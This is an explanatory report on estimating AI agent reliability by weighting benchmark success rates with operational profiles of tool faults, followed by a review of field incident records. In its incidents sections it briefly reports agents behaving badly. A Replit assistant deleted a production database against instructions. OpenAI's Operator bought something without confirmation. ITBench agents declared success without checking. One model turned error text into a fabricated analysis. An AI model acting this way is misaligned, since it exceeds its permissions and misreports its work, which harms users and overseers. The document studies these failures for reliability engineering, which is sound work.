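The method comes from telephone software. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, John Musa recalls managing software at Bell Labs in 1973, under pressure to deliver more reliable programs in less time. His response was software reliability engineering, which directs effort to the parts of a program that people use most. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes an operational profile as a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". Slides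 by Musa (1999) give part of the profile of a call-forwarding service. For customers without a pager, 18% of operations are voice calls that someone answers, 17% are unanswered voice calls, and 15% are faxes.

*An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Williams, 2014), a tutorial based on Musa's course, shows why usage frequencies matter. Suppose a program has two operations with ten faults each, and users choose operation A 90% of the time. Engineers have ten hours and can fix one fault an hour. If they split the time equally, five faults remain in each operation, so the average weighted by use is five. If they spend nine hours on A and one on B, the weighted average falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8.

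To build a profile, Williams lists everyone and everything that can start an operation, including other systems, and then the operations each one starts. Experts review the list, which typically has 20 to several hundred entries and takes about half an hour of staff time per entry. The frequencies of the operations come from system logs, business records or a similar product, or from estimates if none of these exist.

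An agent's profile also has to include the condition of its tools. Juhlin (1992), in *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability*, made a similar division for telephone systems, with one profile for usage and another for the configuration of the system. For an agent, the procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the requests into classes, such as flight lookups and rebookings.
2. Estimate how often each class occurs, and how often each kind of fault occurs within it.
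3. Measure the agent's success rate for each combination of class and fault, using fault injection for the faults.
4. Multiply each success rate by the frequency of its combination and add the results.

Step 2 is hardest for silent faults, which leave no error in the log. The airline would have to compare a sample of tool results with a trusted source, and a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If all 200 results in a sample are correct, up to 1.5% of all results could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 10% of seven-call runs would contain a wrong result if the errors were independent.

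### A worked example

The success rates in this example come from Zhu and colleagues' ToolMaze results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the standard prompt. The frequencies in the table are invented, and ToolMaze's simulated tasks stand in for the operator's real ones.

| Condition | Share of runs | Success rate | Share × success (points) | Loss from faults (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 80% | 77% | 61.60 | – |
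| Explicit transient | 12% | 49% | 5.88 | 3.36 |
| Explicit permanent | 4% | 27% | 1.08 | 2.00 |
| Silent transient | 3% | 5.75% | 0.17 | 2.14 |
| Silent permanent | 1% | 6% | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **68.79** | **8.21** |

The expected success rate is 68.8%, 8.2 points below the nominal score of 77%. The tasks are the same in every condition, so faults account for the whole gap. With the same measurements, an equally weighted average of the four fault conditions gives 21.9%, a gap of 55 points. That average assumes that every run has a fault and that each kind is equally common.

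The last column shows where improvements would help most. Silent faults occur in only 4% of runs but cause more than a third of the loss. In the audit example, where up to 10% of runs could contain a silent fault, these faults alone could cause a loss of about 7 points.

The operator can also use the table to estimate how much a change would help before making it. When the prompt warned of failures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 75.5%, 39.5%, 27.75% and 25.25% under the four kinds of fault. The weighted total rises by 3.9 points to 72.7%, assuming that the 76.25% listed beside those results is the warned agent's score with working tools. If every run had a fault, the improvement would be 20 points.

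ToolMaze's tasks need about seven calls on average, so if faults are independent, a fault rate of about 3% per call would affect 20% of runs. An operator whose failures come in bursts would need to count affected runs directly.

### Uncertain frequencies

The frequencies in a profile are estimates too. If between 10% and 30% of runs contained a fault, with the same mix of kinds, Claude Sonnet 4.6's expected success would lie between 72.9% and 64.7%. Tunctürk and colleagues turn a usage log into such ranges. If $m_k$ of the $M$ runs in a log belong to class $k$, the expected frequency of that class lies between

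$$\frac{m_k}{M+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m_k+s}{M+s}.$$

The number $s$ acts like a few extra runs of unknown class. The lower limit is the frequency of class $k$ if none of these runs belong to it, and the upper limit is the frequency if all of them do. With $s = 2$ and a log of 100 runs, a fault that never appeared in the log could have a frequency of up to 2%.

If the profile in the worked example came from such a log, the expected success rate would lie between 67.6% and 69.0%. This range is too narrow to use alone because it leaves out sampling error. Another 100 runs would contain a different number of faults, and that variation would move the estimate by about 3.6 points in either direction.

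In their chemical-hazard study, Tunctürk and colleagues assumed the profile and didn't use this formula. They combined that profile with ranges for the success rates to find out whether three models voting together are more reliable than one. Each model looked up nine substances ten times each, and no model failed on a substance with only one hazard statement.

| System | Failures, substances with several statements | Estimated failure rate | Chance of ten correct answers in a row |
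|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% | 69–99.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% | 26–42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% | 0.9–1.6% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | 3.6–6.2% | 53–70% |
| Vote, from its actual results | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% | 60–89% |

Voting was much better than the weakest model but not clearly better than the best one. It corrected 36 of the 37 failures by single models. In the remaining case, a Gemini call failed after repeated 503 errors, leaving only two models to vote. One of them omitted a statement. The calculation didn't include this two-model fallback, so it left out the only way the vote failed.

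The ranges in the table treat ten attempts at one substance as ten independent tests. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once, GPT-5-mini's range widened to 0.4–33.5% and the vote's to 4.8–40.7%. Nine substances are too few to tell whether GPT-5-mini or the vote is more reliable.

HIP-LLM, a method from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, instead applies ranges to the assessor's prior beliefs about success rates. The method also allows the frequencies to be uncertain, but its tests used fixed numbers for them.

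In a simplified version of HIP-LLM's method, the assessor's prior belief acts like $\alpha$ earlier successes and $\beta$ earlier failures. If an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs with a certain fault, its estimated success rate is $(3+\alpha)/(10+\alpha+\beta)$. If the assessor is unsure about the prior and lets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ each vary from 1 to 3, the estimate ranges from 29% to 43%. With 300 successes in 1,000 runs, the range narrows to between 30.0% and 30.2%. HIP-LLM also shares evidence between related types of task, so results on one kind of coding question affect the estimate for another.

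The method's case study used four models and two sets each of coding and reading questions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues varied the share of harder reading questions while keeping the test results the same. GPT-4o did far worse on the harder set than on the easier one, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84% and 90%. Weighting the published accuracies gives these success rates:

| Share of harder questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
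|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 52% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

The models are almost equal for a user with mostly easy questions and 26 points apart for a user with mostly hard ones.

The study's overall ranking is less dependable because it doesn't match the table of published accuracies. With the study's standard weights, those accuracies give GPT-4o a success rate of about 68%, the lowest of the four models. Yet the paper ranks GPT-4o second and reports success rates of roughly 80 to 87% for all four.

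A simulation with a known success rate of 58.6% tested how much the right profile helps. With small samples, HIP-LLM's central estimates were off by 0.4 to 1.2 points when it used the true profile, and by 1.1 to 1.5 points when it used weights based on dataset size. The large-sample results appear to contain an error, because two of the three reported medians lie outside their own 90% intervals.

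### Why reliability differs between users

Zhao argues that the reliability of a language model service depends on who uses it. Two people can run the same program and have different failure rates, because one often sends requests that trigger a fault and the other rarely does. They may also disagree about whether an outcome, such as handing a difficult booking to staff, counts as a failure.

Two agents can rank differently for different operators, depending on how often tools fail. Under the invented profile, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ToolMaze scores give an expected success rate of 65.8%, three points below Claude Sonnet 4.6's. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate drops less when tools fail, so it would complete more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 if the same mix of faults affected more than 34% of runs.

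Zhao proposes that a reliability claim should name the users, the task, the failures it covers and the version of the service. In one hypothetical example, a company will accept a customer-support model only if serious failures affect fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations, with 95% confidence. Its tests give an estimate of 1.8% and an upper confidence limit of 2.9%. The estimate is below 2.5% but the upper limit isn't, so the company shouldn't accept the model on this evidence. More tests might show that the true rate is low enough.

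Zhao accepts that benchmarks remain useful for comparing models and finding weaknesses. Weighting their results by how often each fault occurs can help estimate reliability, but it can't replace missing tests. If nobody has measured how an agent handles a certain fault, the operator has no success rate to weight.

### How many runs a claim needs

An operator first has to decide what failure rate it can accept from the agent. Williams describes a telephone service with a limit of 200 failures per million calls. The telephone network, operating system and hardware account for 100 of these, which leaves 100 for the new software. Similarly, if an airline can tolerate failures in 3% of requests and unavoidable outages cause 2%, the agent can cause only another 1%.

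To support a claim that the agent is at least 99% reliable, the airline could test it on requests drawn at random from its profile. If the agent were only 99% reliable, it would pass $n$ independent runs in a row with probability $0.99^n$. For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

The airline therefore needs 299 runs without a failure. To claim 99.9% reliability, it would need 2,995 such runs. Each failure raises the number of runs needed, as the table shows. The table's last column applies to a weaker claim and comes from *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of how to certify systems trained by reinforcement learning.

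| Failures in the test | Runs for 99% reliability, 95% confidence | Runs for 95% reliability, 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 45 |
| 1 | 473 | 77 |
| 2 | 628 | 105 |
| 3 | 773 | 132 |

An agent has to be much more reliable than the claimed rate to have a good chance of passing. An agent with a true reliability of 99.5% would complete 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time, and one with 99.9% would do so 74% of the time. The airline must also set the number of allowed failures before testing. If it keeps starting new tests until the agent passes one, the result no longer has 95% confidence.

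Estimating a failure rate precisely can take more runs than showing that it is below a limit. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which deals with tests of AI systems, uses an approximation for low failure rates. If $\hat p$ is the expected failure rate and $d$ is the acceptable error in either direction, it gives

$$n = \frac{z^2\,\hat p}{d^2},$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Measuring a failure rate of about 2% to within half a point takes about 3,100 runs.

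Testing each condition separately can reduce the number of runs needed if the tester divides them sensibly. ToolMaze has 400 tasks in each of its five conditions. If each result were one independent run, the weighted estimate of 68.8% would have a margin of error of about 3.4 points, even if the frequency of each condition were known exactly. Most of this error comes from the condition without faults, which has 80% of the weight. If about 1,590 of the 2,000 runs were in that condition, 280 had explicit transient faults and 130 were split among the other three faults, the margin would fall to about 1.9 points. This division works well for estimating overall reliability, but 130 runs are too few to learn much about how the agent handles each of the three rarer faults.

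### Rare faults and shared outages

A test that follows the profile may miss rare faults. A fault that affects 1% of runs has a 5% chance of not appearing in 299 runs, and one that affects 0.1% has a 74% chance. Testers can make sure a rare fault appears by injecting it, but only if somebody has thought of it.

The weighted sum, like any average, can also hide rare but severe harm. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps its measures separate and recommends setting minimum acceptable results before testing. An airline could likewise require 99% success overall and no duplicate payments in a separate test where replies are lost.

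Some faults affect many runs at once. Suppose an airline receives 1,000 requests a day, spread evenly, and its booking service is down 1% of the time. The profile predicts that ten requests a day will hit an outage. If all the downtime in a 30-day month comes in one block of about seven hours, 300 requests will hit it. The monthly average is the same, but the airline needs far more staff that day.

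The log for that month contains 300 affected runs but only one outage, and the next month might have none or three. To estimate how often outages occur, an operator needs a log that covers many outages, regardless of how many requests it contains.

Backups may fail on the same tasks for similar reasons. If two agents each fail independently on 5% of tasks, both will fail on only 0.25%. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed on the same tasks, so multiplying their failure rates underestimates how often both fail. Tunctürk and colleagues include a setting for shared causes of failure. When they assumed that every failure of the best model came from a cause that also affected the other two, the upper limit on the vote's failure rate rose from 6.2% to 7.2%. The increase was small because the best model rarely failed.

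### When to measure again

Because a reliability estimate applies to only one version of the agent and its services, Pan and colleagues advise operators to record every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retest the parts it affects. Some changes are outside the operator's control. Zhao cites a study that found that ChatGPT's behaviour differed substantially between versions only months apart.

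The weighted sum keeps success rates and frequencies separate, so if only the frequencies change, the operator can recalculate the expected success rate without running the agent again. In the worked example, if the share of runs with a fault doubles from 20% to 40% and the mix of faults stays the same, the expected success rate falls from 68.8% to 60.6%. A new model or prompt, however, can change every success rate, including those for faults it was not meant to address.

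An improvement in one service can affect both how often a fault occurs and how much damage it does. For example, if the airline's booking service begins to accept idempotency keys, lost replies may be just as common as before but do less damage. The airline would have to repeat its tests with lost replies but could keep its results for other faults.

### Agents with no fixed list of tasks

The objection that an open-ended agent has no stable profile applies to this method too. In response to a similar concern about language models, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that engineers routinely refine profiles as new usage data arrive, without changing the calculation method. Refining the profile works for gradual changes, such as a winter rise in rebookings, but it doesn't help with a task that nobody has tested.

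An operator can group requests that fit none of the tested classes and calculate the lowest and highest overall success rates they allow. Suppose they make up 5% of requests, and the agent's expected success rate on the other 95% is 68.8%. Its overall rate would be 65.4% if it failed on all the unfamiliar requests and 70.4% if it succeeded on all of them. If half the requests were unfamiliar, the range would be 34% to 84%, which is too wide to be useful. The operator could narrow it by restricting the agent to the tested classes and sending everything else to staff, but the estimate would still have to include any unfamiliar requests the agent accepts by mistake.

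How exact the profile must be also depends on the agent. A weighted average lies between the lowest and highest success rates in it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would score between 84% and 90% on any mix of the two sets of reading questions, so its users hardly need to know the mix, but GPT-4o could score anywhere from 55% to 91%. Tool faults make success rates vary much more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 77% of ToolMaze runs without faults and about 6% of runs with silent faults. An operator therefore needs only a rough estimate of how often tasks of similar difficulty occur, but a good estimate of how often its tools return wrong data.

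Zhao would extend an agent's profile to cover which tools are available, what permissions the agent has, the state of the systems it acts on and how people are involved. When the evidence can't support a single figure, Zhao recommends giving a conservative bound or stating that the claim is unsupported. The developer of a general-purpose agent can still publish its success rate for each type of task and fault, and each customer can then weight those rates by how often each type occurs in its own deployment.

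## What records from deployed agents show

An operator can check predictions from fault tests against what the agent does in use. The fault experiments described so far do not include this check, because they report scores from test environments but no failure rates for the same agents in the field. Most records from deployed agents are of something else, such as failed calls to a language model or incidents that somebody happened to notice.

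### What would show that a test predicts failures

Suppose an operator deploys an agent with a predicted success rate of 68.8%, as in the worked example, and staff check the outcomes of 300 randomly chosen runs. The margin of error would be about plus or minus 5 points, which is small enough to distinguish 68.8% from the nominal score of 77%.

A result near 69% would support the prediction, but it could also occur if the operator overestimated both how often tools fail and how well the agent recovers, since those errors could cancel out. Comparing predicted and observed success under each kind of fault would reveal this, if staff can identify the runs with silent faults.

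An operator needs several agents doing the same work to find out whether a test ranks them correctly. A random ranking of three agents has a one in six chance of being correct, and a random ranking of five has a one in 120 chance. The operator also has to assign requests at random. If staff send the hardest bookings to the agent they trust most, the best agent may have the highest failure rate.

### Error rates in production

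The largest published counts of errors concern calls to the language model. *State of AI Engineering*, a report by the monitoring software company Datadog, draws on records from more than a thousand of the company's customers. The share of calls that returned an error fell from 5% in February 2026 to 2% in March. Rate limits, which a provider imposes when a customer sends too many requests, caused 60% of the errors in February and almost a third in March. Other errors fell much less, from about 2% of calls to about 1.4%.

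Both monthly figures are far below the 20% fault rate that Rabanser and colleagues used in their tests. If errors were independent, a run with ten model calls would have an 18% chance of at least one error at the March rate and a 40% chance at the February rate. The share of runs affected is probably lower, because rate limits tend to come in bursts and each failed retry adds another error to the count. The figures don't show how many runs failed because of these errors, or how often the agents' tools broke.

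Logs of tool errors have a different weakness, because they mix the model's own bad calls with failures of the tools. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking work, the share of tool calls that returned an error ranged from 2.3% for GPT-5.4 to 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Terminal commands, which the models write themselves, failed 11% of the time, while file operations failed 0.3%. Much of the difference between models probably comes from their own bad calls, since an outage would affect any model that used the tool. An operator who counted every logged error as a tool failure would overestimate how often the tools fail, especially with a weaker model.

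### Twenty-two incidents in one system

The most detailed field record covers a single personal assistant that sends messages over WhatsApp and Discord. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents from eight weeks of continuous operation. The assistant had about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing an evening digest, and its operator had 4,286 software tests and 827 other automatic checks in place.

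Wu calls a failure silent if an error signal existed but never reached a person in a form they could act on. This happened at least 28 times in the 22 incidents. The term is broader than "silent fault" because other software can lose an error message that a tool reported clearly. In one case, a model provider refused requests because a free quota had run out. Three programs passed the error along, each dropping some of the explanation, and the operator received only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway".

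In another incident, a malformed character broke a request, and the service returned error 400. A logging function printed the error where the next program expected data, so the error text went into a cache. A language model looking for patterns in the cache then wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the assistant sent to its user as a routine digest. The most important fix was to send log messages to a separate output.

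Wu sorts the incidents into five classes by cause. The last column compares each class with the fault tests described earlier.

| Cause | Incidents | Example | Coverage by fault tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the platform | 1 | A command missing from macOS made a tool wrapper fail every time. | The resulting error, but not its cause |
| Wrong design assumption | 4 | A program read the model's answer by line position, so one missing line shifted every later field. | Changed tool formats, but not misread answers from the model |
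| Lost or diluted error | 5 | The exhausted quota reached the operator as a bare error 502. | Errors shown to the agent, but not alerts meant for staff |
| Fabrication from polluted text | 4 | The model turned error messages into an industry analysis. | False or malformed tool results, but rarely old alerts or unlabelled notes |
| Missed operating step or blind diagnostic tool | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. | Very little, because the tester starts every run |

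Fault tests provide the least coverage of the largest class of failures. A success rate counts only jobs that run, so a job that never starts doesn't lower it. An operator can catch these missed jobs by comparing the jobs that should have run with those that did.

Some incidents also began with the agent's own correct work. In one, the agent finished a task and saved a note in HEARTBEAT.md. The software around it treated any text in that file as an instruction to reply with a fixed code when nothing needed attention, and then removed the code from outgoing messages, so the user received no replies for 13 hours. A wrapper that alters tool results would not reproduce this failure, because the file tool worked correctly.

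According to Wu, the failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days, although one of the outages described lasted only nine hours. In the 60-day case, macOS had blocked a backup. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that looked normal. People discovered about 70% of the silent failures by noticing something wrong in the assistant's output.

These incidents prove that such failures can happen, and they show testers which mechanisms to imitate. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because Wu doesn't count the runs that went well, and one incident can affect a single message or every reply for half a day. They also can't show what share of failures is silent, because Wu included only incidents with a silent phase and a completed investigation, which leaves out failures that nobody has noticed yet. Wu and an AI assistant, Claude, ran the system and classified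 the incidents without independent reviewers, and Claude also drafted the paper.

### Incidents without a broken tool

Rabanser and colleagues open their paper with three better-known failures. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Rabanser and colleagues match two of their measures to each incident and conclude that testing could have identified all three weaknesses before release:

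- **Replit:** the severity of rule violations, and whether the agent still obeys when a tester rewords the instructions.
- **Operator:** compliance with rules such as asking for confirmation, and whether the agent takes similar steps from run to run.
- **New York City chatbot:** whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and whether it gets the same question right every time.

None of the six matches is to fault robustness, and none of the descriptions involves a broken tool or a wrong record. On this evidence, the incidents are failures with working tools, so they don't belong in the fault term of the gap, and an agent that passes every fault test could still delete a database. Such failures lower the nominal score if the benchmark checks for them and fall into the scoring term if it doesn't.

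An outsider can't always tell whether an incident came from a faulty tool or from the model itself. Rabanser and colleagues also describe an Air Canada chatbot that told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, although the airline's policy ruled this out. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. The model may have invented the rule, or it may have read an outdated policy page, which would be a silent fault in its tools. They don't say which happened, and the customer would have seen the same answer either way.

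The claim that the measures could have given a warning is plausible for compliance. A test that asks an agent to buy something and checks whether it seeks confirmation would probably expose an agent that often doesn't. The claim is less convincing for consistency, because a chatbot that gives the same illegal advice every time scores a perfect 1 on outcome consistency, and an agent that always skips confirmation is also consistent. A calibration test would have flagged the chatbot only if it included the kind of legal question the chatbot got wrong.

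Rabanser and colleagues also made the matches after the events, and they didn't test the three products. With twelve measures, it is easy to find one that fits a known failure. A test of the claim would set a threshold for each measure before release, then count the incidents it predicted, the incidents it missed and the false alarms.

Wu's results suggest that hindsight makes a large difference to what automatic checks can catch. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks in place at the time could have caught them. Those checks could have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, they missed the problem because nobody had thought to check for anything of that type. The checks Wu added after the incidents would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the 15.

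### More realistic tasks

Some benchmarks come closer to field conditions by giving agents messy, realistic tasks. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) examined 310 runs of ITBench, in which agents investigate outages in IT systems. They labelled each run with up to 14 types of failure. Failed runs by Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest of the three models, had an average of 2.6 types, compared with 4.7 for Kimi-K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B.

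The strongest sign of a failed run was poor verification, in which the agent declared success without properly checking the system. This fits the results on silent faults, since an agent that doesn't check its work is unlikely to notice false data. However, the article lists poor verification among both fatal and recoverable failures, so it may sometimes be a sign of failure rather than the cause. Kimi-K2 often responded to small tool errors by abandoning work on the outage to debug its own scripts. Repeated steps were a poor warning sign, because they appeared in over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs.

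The outages in ITBench are the problem the agent has to solve, not faults in its tools. The analysis has no matching runs in which every tool worked, so it can't show how many failures the tool errors caused.

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) built the 100 tasks in *ShellBench* from common patterns in more than 10 million real requests, so the tasks are closer to what people ask personal assistants to do. Most tasks come with a large collection of emails, calendars, receipts and other files, some of them outdated or contradictory. The December 2026 version covers 19 models in five scaffolds, with 84,600 attempts. An attempt passes only if it meets every requirement for correctness and safety.

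| | Average of all models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempts that passed | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| At least one pass in three attempts | 59.9% | 75.1% |
| Three passes in three attempts | 26.5% | 48.8% |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, yet it failed more than a third of its attempts. In one task, strict scoring rather than outdated files caused most of the failures. The agent had to choose a restaurant for a group dinner. A saved record listed one restaurant as open, but an email showed that it was closed for a private event. The agent chose the right venue in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed. Another 518 failed only because the answer didn't name the files that supported the choice. At least in this task, agents can evidently handle a false record when another file contradicts it.

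The language model used as a judge also adds errors. GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the 100 tasks, although it was one of the models under test. When people reviewed a sample of its decisions, they disagreed with 16 of the 80 requirements it had marked as failed and 12 of the 198 it had marked as passed. One wrong "fail" is enough to make an entire attempt fail. Koc (2026) adds in the November announcement, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, that some of the variation between attempts may come from the judge, which graded each run only once.

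ShellBench doesn't include a clean-file version of its tasks, so its scores don't measure how much unclean files affect agents' performance. The published data also don't separate agents' mistakes from failures of the test equipment. The tasks come from real requests, but the average score weights them equally, regardless of how often people make each kind of request.

### What review and reporting leave out

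Even good field records can give the wrong failure rate, because people often correct an agent before its mistakes take effect. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and survey answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 31 respondents who answered a question about how they evaluated their agents, 74% named human checking, the most common method. In 68% of systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no benchmark of their own, so they had no test score to compare with results in use.

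An agent's incident log reflects the performance of the agent and its reviewers together. Suppose one agent makes a mistake in 10% of runs and reviewers catch 80% of those mistakes, so 2% of its runs end in an incident. Another agent makes a mistake in 4% of runs and works without review, so 4% of its runs end in an incident. The first agent looks twice as reliable in the logs, even though it makes mistakes more often. If the operator removed the reviewers because of that record, the first agent's incident rate would rise from 2% to 10%.

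Short runs have a similar effect, because they give faults fewer chances to occur. Some teams also limit the damage an agent can do. At one company, an agent that investigates outages can write reports for engineers but can't change the live system. A low incident rate under such limits is weak evidence of how the same agent would perform with more freedom.

Operators can correct for selective review if they also check some of the runs they would otherwise trust. At least two of the teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed send low-confidence answers to experts and check a random sample of the rest. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs have low confidence, and experts find mistakes in 60 of them. They also check a random 80 of the other 800 runs and find mistakes in four. Each run in that sample represents ten of the 800, so an estimated 60 + 4 × 10 = 100 runs contain mistakes, or 10%. Dividing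 the 64 runs with known mistakes by the 280 checked would give 23%, which is far too high because most of the checked runs were low-confidence ones.

What companies choose to publish is harder to correct for. The deleted database made the news because of the damage, and nobody reports the thousands of ordinary runs around it. Surveys have the opposite bias. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues studied agents that had reached users, which leaves out abandoned projects, and some companies' policies kept their teams from taking part. Wu published all 22 investigations, but an operator that had the same failures and didn't investigate them would appear to have had no failures. To make incident counts comparable, operators would also have to publish the number of runs and the share that somebody checked.
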